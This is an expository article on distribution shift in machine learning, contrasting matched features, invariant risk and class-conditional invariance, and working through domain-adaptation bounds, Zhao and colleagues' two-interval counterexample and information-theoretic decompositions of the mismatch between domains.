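# Invariant representations and invariant risks under distribution shift: why matching features does not ensure accurate prediction

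## What does it mean for features or predictions to be invariant across domains?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later applied to. For example, a hospital may use a model trained on another hospital's scans. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, mention a model that learned to recognise land use from satellite pictures of the early 2000s and may struggle with newer buildings. The usual guarantees for supervised learning do not cover such cases, because they assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. Researchers often look for something that stays the same, or is *invariant*, from one setting to the next, and base predictions on it. There are several reasonable candidates for this invariant, which are easy to confuse, and having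 one does not generally mean having the others.

### Polar bears on snow and on grass

CLIP models learn from captioned web images and can then classify a photograph by selecting the best-fitting name from a list. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gathered animal photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and used one CLIP model to classify the photographs using the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a standard image dataset. The model recognised 97.62% of the polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass.

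Part of that gap comes from how Wang and colleagues built the dataset. They kept only animals for which the same model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, then paired each animal's best background with its worst. Still, models not used in the selection also did worse on the hard photographs. The largest model tested fell from 87.57% to 76.96% accuracy across the dataset. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the background is not the whole cause, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues, more generally, that a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model relies on the background. A bear photographed on grass, for example, might also be dirtier or farther from the camera.

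Composite images avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter changes only the background. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto random backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes. They compared each scene's embedding (the list of numbers a model computes from an image) with the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. For one size of model, the similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for the newer SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for models trained on ImageNet's labels. So information about the background seems to remain in the features, nearly separate from the object, and a classifier built on those features can use it.

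### Domains, features and errors

*Learning Invariant Representations and Risks for Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes the data as drawn in two steps. The first step draws a domain index D, which is either S (the source) or T (the target). The second draws an input X and its label Y from that domain's distribution. In the polar bear example, the source could be photographs of animals on snow and the target photographs of animals on grass, where X is the photograph and Y is the animal's name.

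A learned map g turns the input into a representation Z = g(X), also called the features, and a predictor h turns the features into an answer. The error of h in each domain is its average loss there:

ε_S(h) = E[ loss(Y, h(Z)) | D = S ]

ε_T(h) = E[ loss(Y, h(Z)) | D = T ]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the error is the share of wrong answers. For the polar bears, the error was 2.38% in the source and 29.09% in the target.

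How much of this a learner can check depends on the available data. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the setting of *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), the learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. It can compare the features of the two domains but not the labels that go with them, so it cannot measure ε_T(h). Semi-supervised domain adaptation, which Li and colleagues study, adds a few target labels, usually far fewer than there are source labels. These give a noisy indication of whether the same features go with the same labels in both domains. Domain generalization is more difficult because the model has to predict in entirely new domains at test time, without target examples to guide its adaptation, as *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) explains. The learner typically has several training domains, so D takes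 more than two values, and it can compare only those domains with one another.

### Measuring a mismatch in bits

Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the reduction:

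I(D;Z) = H(D) − H(D|Z)

It is the number of bits that the features carry about the domain, and it is zero exactly when Z and D are independent. Conditional mutual information does the same for someone who already knows a further variable:

I(D;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|D,Z)

This is how many bits the domain adds about the label once the features are known.

The other two measures compare distributions directly. Write P for the distribution of Z in the source and Q for its distribution in the target. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one set A of feature values:

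TV(P,Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It runs from 0 to 1 and is a difference in probability, so its unit is not the bit. Li and colleagues use a relative of it that allows only the sets a given family of classifiers can pick out; if the family can pick out every set, the two coincide. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of an even mixture minus the average entropy of its parts:

JS(P,Q) = H(½P + ½Q) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

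When the two domains are equally likely, the mixture is the overall distribution of Z, so the formula becomes H(Z) − H(Z|D), which is again I(D;Z).

Suppose Z records only whether the background is snow, which it is in 90% of source photographs and 10% of target photographs, and the domains are equally common. Uncertainty about the domain falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits once Z is known, so I(D;Z) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are both 0.53 bits. The total variation is 0.8, so a person who guesses the domain from the background will be right with probability (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90% of the time.

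### Three conditions called invariance

The most direct condition is that the features Z are independent of the domain D, or I(D;Z) = 0. The features then have the same distribution in every domain, so no classifier could use them to tell which domain a photograph came from better than chance. This is called an *invariant representation*, or matched features, and is the goal of domain-adversarial training.

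*Invariant risk* is the condition that the label Y is independent of the domain D given the features Z, or I(D;Y|Z) = 0. The label distribution for each feature value must be the same across domains, but the feature value itself may be common in one domain and rare in another. This is the idea behind invariant risk minimization.

One can also compare features within each class, such as those of polar bears in the source and polar bears in the target. *Class-conditional invariance* means that Z is independent of D given Y, or I(D;Z|Y) = 0. Some work on adaptation calls it generalized label shift.

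Class-conditional invariance can hold even when feature matching and invariant risk both fail. Let Y = 1 for a polar bear and 0 for any other animal. Half of the source photographs show polar bears, but only a tenth of the target photographs do. Let Z = 1 when a detector finds white fur, which happens for 90% of polar bears and 10% of other animals. These rates are the same in both domains, so class-conditional invariance holds. But Z = 1 in 50% of source photographs and 18% of target photographs, so the features do not match. Of the photographs with Z = 1, 90% show a polar bear in the source and only 50% in the target, so the invariant risk fails too.

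| Condition | Name in fairness research | Mismatch in the white-fur example |
|---|---|---|
| Z independent of D | independence | 0.085 bits |
| Y independent of D given Z | sufficiency | 0.062 bits |
| Z independent of D given Y | separation | 0 bits |

The names in the middle column come from research on algorithmic fairness, which uses the same three conditions with a person's demographic group in place of the domain. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* applies the conditions to a model's score rather than its features. For yes-or-no decisions, independence means equal acceptance rates across groups, and separation means equal true positive and false positive rates. According to *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, early work on fair representations took its independence penalties from domain adaptation.

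*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the features Z satisfy independence or separation, so does any score that depends on Z alone. Sufficiency may not carry over, because a predictor can give the same score to two feature values with different odds of a positive label. If two groups mix those values in different proportions, the odds at that score differ between the groups. This problem does not arise if the score is the true probability of the label given Z.

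"Sufficiency" has a second meaning in this literature. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) calls a representation Z sufficient when, within each domain, it keeps all the information that X carries about Y. Z = X always meets this definition, but the same input may still have different labels in two domains, in which case I(D;Y|Z) is above zero.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The three conditions describe what stays the same. A parallel vocabulary describes what changes. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways,

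p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the factor that moves. In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. More grass and less snow is a plausible case, since a polar bear on grass is still a polar bear. In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. (Many authors also say "label shift" more loosely, for any difference in label frequencies.) *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) associates the strict kind with problems in which the label causes the inputs, and gives the example of an infection: prevention makes the disease rarer, but the clinical picture of those who have it stays as it was.

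Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). Both of those papers also require p(x) to stay fixed, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) does not. The looser definition is more practical because real domains often differ in both p(x) and p(y|x). It also fits the measure that Federici and colleagues propose, in which the total shift is the sum of covariate shift, I(X;D), and concept shift, I(Y;D|X). Under the looser definition, the categories overlap. The white-fur example is a pure label shift in the feature Z, but it is also a concept shift because the share of polar bears among white-furred animals fell from 90% to 50%.

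These definitions apply to Z as well as to X, but the type of shift can differ between the two. If X has strict label shift, so does Z, whatever the map g, because when p(x|y) is the same in every domain, p(z|y) is too. Covariate shift may not carry over, because g can discard a part of X that helps to predict the label. If the distribution of that part varies between domains, p(y|z) can differ between them even though p(y|x) does not.

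Concept shift is also hard to define when the source and target share no inputs. If the source contains only snow and the target only grass, the source has no label distribution for grassy photographs to compare with the target's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure, an average difference between the two labelling rules, can then take arbitrary values. The paper instead uses optimal transport to pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, and compares labels within the pairs. Without a method like this, one has to assume *overlap*, which means that every feature value that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. Perfectly matched features meet this condition automatically.

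### The best possible predictor

A *Bayes-optimal predictor* is one with the lowest possible expected loss given the features, so which predictor is optimal depends on the loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset. A forecaster who knew the true process and always predicted the true mean had an average absolute error of 0.97. Another who predicted 0.05 every day did slightly better, with an error of 0.96. The mean is optimal for squared error, but a median is optimal for absolute error, and a forecaster who predicted the median had an error of 0.86.

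The most familiar loss for classification is 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes. With two labels, 0 and 1, the optimal predictor answers 1 when p(Y=1|z) is above one half and 0 otherwise. Log loss applies to predictors that output probabilities. It equals −log₂ q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the true label. The optimal predictor under log loss reports the true distribution p(y|z), and its average loss is exactly H(Y|Z), the lowest achievable. Li and colleagues base their training method on this fact.

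Suppose 70% of the photographs with a given feature value show polar bears. Under 0–1 loss, the best prediction is "polar bear", which is wrong 30% of the time. Under log loss, the best prediction is a probability of 0.7, which gives an average loss of 0.88 bits. Under absolute loss, with polar bears labelled 1 and everything else 0, the best prediction is the median label, 1. Its average loss is 0.30, compared with 0.42 for predicting 0.7.

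In each case the optimum depends on the data only through p(y|z), the label distribution given the features. If this distribution is the same in both domains, a single predictor is optimal in both. Under log loss, a shared optimal predictor also implies a shared p(y|z), at least for feature values that occur in both domains. This implication fails under 0–1 loss because the best prediction depends only on which label is most likely. If 60% of examples with some feature value are polar bears in one domain and 90% are in the other, the best prediction is "polar bear" in both.

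The name "invariant risk" can easily be misread as equal risk across domains, because in statistics the risk of a predictor is its expected loss. The condition I(D;Y|Z) = 0 requires only that the label distribution at each feature value be the same in every domain. Error is an average over the feature values that occur in a domain, and some values are harder to classify than others. If more of the target's bears are blurred or half hidden, the same optimal predictor will make more mistakes there. The effect is well known in fairness research. *Classification* points out that when positive outcomes are more common in one group than in another, even an optimal predictor will generally have different error rates in the two.

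## Can features match perfectly while prediction fails in the new domain?

Yes, a predictor can be right about every source example and wrong about every target example even when the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains. The belief that matching features would be enough came from a theorem about target error. The theorem is correct, but one of its three terms is very hard to measure, and most researchers assumed it was small.

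### The bound behind feature matching

The theorem dates from 2006, when Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, asked what makes a representation useful in a domain without labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, later gave it the form below. It concerns a family H of predictors, such as all linear ones, that choose between the labels 0 and 1. Write ε_S(h,h′) for the share of source examples on which two predictors h and h′ disagree, and ε_T(h,h′) for the same share in the target. Two quantities then describe the pair of domains:

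d(S,T) = max over h, h′ in H of |ε_S(h,h′) − ε_T(h,h′)|

λ* = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

The divergence d is the most that the rate of disagreement between two members of H can change from one domain to the other. (The 2010 paper defines it as twice this and then halves it in the bound.) It is never larger than the total variation, because it considers only the sets on which two members of H disagree. The best joint error, λ*, belongs to the single predictor h* that does best on the two domains together. It is the sum of that predictor's source error and target error. For every h in H,

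ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S,T) + λ*

If the source error is 5%, the divergence is 3% and the best joint error is 4%, the target error is at most 12%. The published versions add terms to account for finite sample sizes, and these terms shrink as the samples get larger.

The proof compares h with h*. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h,h*). The target disagreement ε_T(h,h*) exceeds the source disagreement ε_S(h,h*) by at most d. In the source domain, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h,h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ*, where λ* = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

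In unsupervised domain adaptation, a learner can estimate the source error directly and approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. But λ* depends on target labels, which the learner lacks. Ben-David and colleagues remarked in 2010 that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ* would not need to adapt a source predictor. Their test case was classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They judged λ* negligible and left it out, because a rule that gives positive weight to positive words and negative weight to negative ones should work for both books and kitchenware.

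Ben-David and colleagues had already applied the bound to features in their 2006 paper, with Z in place of X. They assumed that λ* is small for any reasonable map g, concluded that a good representation has both low source error and low divergence, and proposed learning such a representation directly. They knew that the assumption could fail, because one can construct a labelling function that some member of H fits well in the source and that no member fits in the target, but they believed that realistic problems were not like this.

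*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turned the proposal into a widely used method, often called DANN. One part of the network predicts the label, a second part tries to identify the domain, and training adjusts the features to help the first and hinder the second. Ganin and colleagues wrote that once the domains are indistinguishable, a predictor with low source error will "perform well on the target data". They also noted that this requires some predictor to do well in both domains, but nothing in the training enforces that requirement.

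Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, found that most of the recent methods also aligned the two domains through domain-invariant features. According to *Joint Semantic Domain Alignment and Target Classifier Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019), earlier methods usually disregarded λ* as negligible. *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation* (2021) similarly reports that the term is usually assumed to be small and constant. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) still uses this approach, aligning the domains adversarially, freezing the features and then training a predictor on source labels.

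λ* is constant when the features are fixed, but these methods learn the features, so λ* can change during training. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) showed in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* which way it can move. A predictor that works from Z = g(X) has to give the same answer to all inputs that g maps to the same value, so choosing g leaves a smaller family of predictors. The divergence is a maximum over this family, so it can only fall or stay the same, while λ*, a minimum over the family, can only rise or stay the same.

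A rise in λ* is also more than a loosening of the upper bound. By definition, the two errors of any h in H add up to at least λ*, so

ε_T(h) ≥ λ* − ε_S(h)

If λ* is large, a predictor that does well in the source must do badly in the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that matching features, however closely, cannot help when the best shared classifier is bad.

### Features that match because they are empty

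The crudest way to match features is to map every input to the same value, g(x) = c. The two feature distributions are then identical, but the features are useless because every predictor must give the same answer for every input. If the two labels are equally common in both domains, every predictor's error is one half in each, so λ* is 1.

This is a poor objection to the methods above, because they also minimise the source error. When both labels are common in the source, the constant map has a large source error and training would reject it. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* contains a milder real example. Ben-David and colleagues took a tagger that learns parts of speech from the *Wall Street Journal* and applied it to biomedical abstracts, using three representations of the words:

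| Representation | Training loss in the source | Distance between domains (0 to 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection compressed about three million yes-or-no features into 200 numbers without regard to the task. It brought the domains close together but more than doubled the target error. Structural correspondence learning, which relates words to a few "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains, brought them just as close and kept much more of the information the tagger needed. Its target error was the lowest, though less than four percentage points below that of the original features. So in this experiment, the source loss was enough to identify the bad representation. It was natural to hope that low source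 error and low divergence together would ensure low target error.

### Two intervals on top of each other

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, refutes this with an example on the number line. Source inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 0, and target inputs are uniform on the interval from 1 to 2. The labels are

source: Y = 1 if x > −1/2, and 0 otherwise

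target: Y = 1 if x < 3/2, and 0 otherwise

The points labeled 1 therefore lie in the right half of the source and the left half of the target. The rule "answer 1 if x is between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ* = 0 for any family of rules that contains it.

Now let the map g add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so the features match perfectly. But the ones are now above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. The source input −0.2 has label 1 and the target input 1.8 has label 0, and g sends both to 0.8. Whatever a predictor answers at 0.8, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true at every other point (apart from 1/2 itself, which has probability zero), so for every predictor h

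ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1

and λ* has risen from 0 to 1. Improving the source error makes the target error worse by exactly the same amount:

| Predictor | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if z > 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if z > 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 if z < 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A learner without target labels would choose the predictor in the top row, which is wrong about every target example.

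The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds here. Before the map, the domains do not overlap, and the divergence for interval rules is 1. The source error and λ* are both 0, so the bound on the target error is 1, which guarantees nothing. After the map, the divergence is 0 and λ* is 1, so the bound is still 1. The map lowers the divergence, which the learner can estimate, but raises λ*, which it cannot estimate, by the same amount.

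In this example, however, matching made the actual target error worse. Without any map, an interval rule that fits the source perfectly has to start at −1/2 and can end anywhere from 0 upwards. Depending on where it ends, its target error is between 0 and 1/2. With the map, a predictor that fits the source perfectly has a target error of 1.

Differing label frequencies do not cause the failure, since half of the examples have label 1 in both domains. (Zhao and colleagues prove a separate lower bound for domains whose label frequencies differ.) Invariant risk fails because, once z is known, the domain completely determines the label, providing one bit of information about it. Class-conditional invariance also fails, because the examples with label 1 occupy opposite halves of the feature space in the two domains.

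A different map would have worked. Suppose g still adds 1 to source inputs but reflects the target, sending x to 2 − x. Both domains are again uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, but now the points labeled 1 are above 1/2 in both, so the rule "1 if z > 1/2" classifies both perfectly. Sliding and reflecting the target both give a divergence of 0 and allow a source error of 0. An objective made up of those two terms can therefore be equally low for both maps, although reflecting lines up the classes and sliding swaps them. *Co-regularized Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) had described most methods as matching the overall distributions in the hope that the classes would line up as a result.

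### A bound with the labelling functions in it

Zhao and colleagues proposed a bound without λ*. Let f_S(x) be the probability of label 1 for input x in the source, and f_T(x) the same probability in the target. Their Theorem 4.1 is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d(S,T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| }

where E_S and E_T are averages over the source inputs and over the target inputs. (They define the divergence slightly more generally, but it is the same as d when predictors answer only 0 or 1.) If each input has a definite label, E_S|f_S − f_T| is the share of source inputs that the two functions label differently. The third term is therefore a measure of concept shift.

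The proof takes two steps. The target error of h is its disagreement with f_T, and measuring that disagreement in the source instead costs at most d:

ε_T(h) = ε_T(h,f_T) ≤ ε_S(h,f_T) + d(S,T)

In the source, the disagreement between h and f_T is at most the disagreement between h and f_S plus that between f_S and f_T:

ε_S(h,f_T) ≤ ε_S(h) + E_S|f_S − f_T|

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the same bound with E_T, and one may use whichever is smaller.

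The paper states the theorem for any family H, which is too general. The first step treats f_T as one of the predictors that d compares, so H must contain f_T (or f_S, if the steps come in the other order). Suppose H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and one shared rule gives the label 1 to 10% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs. The third term is 0 because the rule is shared, and the divergence is 0 because two constant predictors disagree either everywhere or nowhere. "Always 0" has a source error of 10% and a target error of 50%, so the bound would require 50% to be no more than 10%.

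Ben-David and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2010 with a bound that has the same third term but replaces d with twice the total variation. Total variation covers every set, so their bound holds for any predictor. However, nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They expected the difference between the labelling functions to be small, and they focused on the divergence.

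Zhao and colleagues suggest that their bound is sometimes tighter than the one with λ*, and compare the two on the intervals before the map is applied. For rules that output 0 on one interval and 1 everywhere else, they give λ* = 1 and a third term of 1/2. But a rule with its zeros between −1 and −1/2 makes no source errors and is wrong on about half of the target, so λ* is 1/2 and the two bounds are equal. For rules that output 1 on one interval, λ* is 0 and the older bound is tighter. When the proof applies, their third term can never be smaller than λ*. If f_S belongs to H, it is a candidate for h* with a joint error of 0 + E_T|f_S − f_T|, and the same reasoning works for f_T.

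Even the value of 1/2 is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how one extends f_S to target inputs, which never occur in the source, and f_T to source inputs. If the perfect interval rule serves as both functions, the third term is 0. Chen and Xia raised this difficulty about domains with no inputs in common. It disappears after the map, because both domains then fill the same interval. The labelling functions are then opposite at every point, so the third term is 1 and the bound is exactly the target error of the perfect source predictor. The new bound is better seen as a diagnosis than as a sharper estimate, since it attributes the error to the different labels that the two domains attach to the same features.

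### Covariate shift in the inputs is not enough

Under covariate shift in the inputs, f_S = f_T, so the third term vanishes and the target error is at most the source error plus the divergence. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it then suffices to match the distributions and keep the source error small. That is right if covariate shift carries over to the features, but it may not. For a predictor that works from features, the labelling functions in the bound have to be those of the features:

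f_S(z) = E[ f(X) | g(X) = z, D = S ]

f_T(z) = E[ f(X) | g(X) = z, D = T ]

In each domain, the probability of label 1 at a feature value z is the average of the shared function f over the inputs that g maps to z, weighted by how common those inputs are in that domain. Suppose g maps two kinds of photograph to the same feature value, and the first kind is always labelled 1 and the second always labelled 0. If they occur in a ratio of nine to one in the source and one to nine in the target, the probability of label 1 at that feature value is 0.9 in the source and 0.1 in the target, although each photograph has the same label in both domains. To rule this out for every pair of domains, g must never merge inputs with different label probabilities. An invertible map meets this condition because it maps different inputs to different feature values.

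*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* defines the labelling function of the features as an average over one domain's inputs. It then writes a single function for both domains, so the notation doesn't show that the two averages could differ.

The two-interval example is also a case of covariate shift, because one rule labels every input correctly. The map gives each source input x the same feature as the target input x + 2, which always has the opposite label. The third term can therefore be 0 for the inputs but 1 for the features.

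Johansson and colleagues give another example, in which the good and bad representations are equally simple. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and its label is 1 whenever the second coordinate is positive. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The representation keeps one coordinate and drops the other. Each coordinate is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1 in both domains, so keeping either one matches the features perfectly. Either one also predicts the source labels perfectly, because the label there is 1 whenever the second coordinate is positive and the first is negative. In the target, predicting 1 when the second coordinate is positive is always right, while predicting 1 when the first is negative is always wrong. Source labels and unlabelled target points are not enough to determine which coordinate to keep, even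 given that covariate shift holds and a perfect invariant representation exists.

Both examples depend on a lack of overlap, since no target input occurs in the source. If every target input did occur there, with the same label, a predictor with no source errors would have no target errors, regardless of which inputs g merged. If the predictor made a few source errors, its target error would depend on how much more common the misclassified inputs were in the target. For example, a 1% source error that falls entirely on inputs ten times as common in the target becomes a 10% target error. But overlap is a strong assumption for photographs or text. As Johansson and colleagues point out, it becomes less likely as inputs gain dimensions, which is one reason to look for simpler features.

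### λ* in trained networks

None of this shows how often trained networks learn a bad map. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) acknowledges that λ* may not stay small once the features change and that it is unclear how much λ* increases in practice, but it assumes that λ* stays small.

There is some evidence against that assumption. *Transferability vs. Discriminability* reports experiments in which adversarial training made features easier to transfer but worse at separating the classes. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a measurement of the best joint error itself, which was much higher on features from DANN than on features from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained without feature matching.

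Matching features can still help when it raises λ*, because it also reduces the divergence. Ganin and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results with DANN on standard adaptation tests in image classification and sentiment analysis. The method also has known failures. Zhao and colleagues mention one in which a network trained on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset has to read the photographed house numbers of SVHN, although the two tasks look closely related.

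## How does a mismatch between domains turn into error?

Mutual information measures the mismatch in features, I(D;Z), and the mismatch in labels given those features, I(D;Y|Z), in the same unit, so one can add and compare them. The lowest log loss a single predictor can achieve over both domains depends on I(D;Y|Z) but not on I(D;Z). How much a predictor's errors can differ between domains depends on both.

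### Two ways to split the total mismatch

The total mismatch, I(D;Y,Z), is the number of bits that the features and the label together carry about the domain. It is zero exactly when the pair (Z,Y) has the same distribution in every domain, and then every predictor has the same error in every domain. Adding and subtracting H(D|Z) splits it in two:

I(D;Y,Z) = H(D) − H(D|Y,Z)

= [H(D) − H(D|Z)] + [H(D|Z) − H(D|Y,Z)]

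= I(D;Z) + I(D;Y|Z)

The first bracket is the information the features carry about the domain, and the second is the information the label adds about the domain once the features are known. Mutual information is symmetric, so the second bracket also equals H(Y|Z) − H(Y|D,Z), the form used earlier. Li and colleagues call the two terms "invariant representation" and "invariant risk", and try to make both small. The equation is the chain rule of mutual information, which holds without any assumption about the domains.

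Starting with the label instead gives

I(D;Y,Z) = I(D;Y) + I(D;Z|Y)

The first term is now the difference in label frequencies, which no choice of features can change. The second measures how far the features are from class-conditional invariance.

In the white-fur example, the first order gives 0.085 + 0.062 = 0.147 bits, and the second gives 0.147 + 0. So we can describe the same mismatch either as a difference in features plus a difference in labels given the features, or as only a difference in how common polar bears are. A positive I(D;Y|Z) therefore does not show that the two domains have different labelling standards.

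### The two intervals in bits

In Zhao and colleagues' example, a map slides two intervals on top of each other. Before the map, inputs between −1 and 0 come only from the source and inputs between 1 and 2 only from the target, so I(D;X) = 1 bit. A single rule labels all inputs correctly, so I(D;Y|X) = 0. After the map, the features match, so I(D;Z) = 0, but each feature value has opposite labels in the two domains, so the whole bit has moved into the term that harms prediction, and I(D;Y|Z) = 1 bit.

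It did not have to. The other map, which reflects the target interval, makes both terms zero, so the bit disappears. Since Z is computed from X, the total can fall or stay the same but never rise. To see which will happen, expand I(D;X,Y) by the chain rule, once directly and once with Z first. Equating the results gives

I(D;Y|Z) = I(D;Y|X) + I(D;X|Z) − I(D;X|Y,Z)

The term I(D;X|Z) is the domain information that the map discards, and I(D;X|Y,Z) is the part still missing once the label is known. A map therefore creates disagreement to the extent that the label restores the discarded information. Sliding and reflecting both discard one bit. After sliding, the label restores the whole bit. At z = 0.8, for example, a label of 1 means the source and a label of 0 means the target. After reflecting, the label restores none of it, because it is the same in both domains. A learner without target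 labels can estimate how much domain information a map discards, but not how much of it the labels would restore.

### What a single predictor loses

Suppose that labels from both domains are available and one predictor has to serve the pooled data. Its lowest possible log loss is H(Y|Z). Telling the predictor the domain lowers this to H(Y|Z,D), and showing it the whole input lowers it further to H(Y|X,D). The two reductions are mutual informations, so

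H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X,D) + I(X;Y|Z,D) + I(D;Y|Z)

The derivation uses only the fact that X determines Z. The first term is noise, the uncertainty about the label that remains even when we know both the input and the domain. The second is information about the label that is in the input but not in the features. The third measures how much the relation between features and label differs across domains. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, write this third term as the difference between the lowest losses of two classifiers, one of which also receives the domain index.

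For the two intervals, the terms are as follows, in bits:

| Map | Feature mismatch I(D;Z) | Noise | Label information lost | Disagreement I(D;Y\|Z) | Lowest pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reflect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature mismatch I(D;Z) does not appear in the formula, and in the table it does not predict the loss. The largest possible mismatch occurs with zero loss, because an unrestricted predictor can treat each feature value separately. The constant and sliding maps have the same loss for different reasons. The constant map destroys the information about the label, while the sliding map keeps all of it, but recovering the label also requires knowing the domain.

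Lost information can contribute more to the loss than disagreement between the domains. In the white-fur example, if every photograph's label is clear from the photograph itself, the noise is zero and the pooled loss of 0.425 bits consists of 0.363 bits of lost information and 0.062 bits of disagreement. A better detector would help far more here than closer agreement between the domains.

A mismatch can also increase log loss without causing more mistakes. In the earlier example, a feature value has 60% polar bears in one domain and 90% in the other. If the value is equally common in both, this difference adds 0.09 bits to the log loss, but knowing the domain would not prevent any mistakes, because "polar bear" is the better guess in both.

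### Concept shift sets a minimum for the two losses together

The pooled predictor has seen labels from the target, which a learner often lacks. Federici and colleagues study a model fitted to a training domain and used in a test domain. Their results use the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

which is the extra log loss from predicting q when the labels really follow p. They define the error of a model q(y|x) in a domain as this divergence between the domain's true label distribution and the model's, averaged over the domain's own inputs. So their "error" is an excess over the unavoidable noise. A model can have zero error in this sense and still make many mistakes. "Train error" also refers to the whole training distribution and not to a finite sample of it.

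Write K_S and K_T for these excess losses in the source (training) and target (test) domains, and w_S and w_T for the shares of the data that come from each. Then

w_S K_S + w_T K_T = I(D;Y|X) + E[ KL(p(y|x)‖q(y|x)) ]

where p(y|x) is the label distribution in the pooled data. The last term cannot be negative, so the weighted average of the two excess losses is at least the concept shift I(D;Y|X). Neither weight is larger than 1 − α, where α is the smaller of the two shares, which gives Proposition 1 of Federici and colleagues:

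K_S + K_T ≥ I(D;Y|X) / (1 − α)

With equal shares, the two excess losses add up to at least twice the concept shift. So a model flexible enough to fit the training distribution exactly must have a positive excess loss at test time whenever there is concept shift. This is a published theorem. It resembles the earlier inequality, in which any predictor's source and target errors add up to at least λ*. Unlike λ*, which depends on the family of predictors, the concept shift depends only on the data.

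Their Proposition 2 adds the features. If the model predicts from Z = g(X), then

K_T = I_T(X;Y|Z) + E_T[ KL(p_T(y|z)‖q(y|z)) ]

where the subscript T means that everything is computed in the target. The first term is the label information that the features lose there. The second, which Federici and colleagues call the latent test error, is the cost of using the wrong label distribution for those features. (If g is randomised, the right-hand side is an upper bound.) The same formula holds in the source, and averaging the two formulas for the best pooled predictor recovers the last two terms of the log-loss decomposition.

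They computed these quantities for coloured versions of the MNIST digits. In the simplest version, a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with probability 75%, and a digit from 0 to 4 has label 1 with probability 25%. Each image is red or green. A given colour goes with a given label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Each environment makes up a third of the data.

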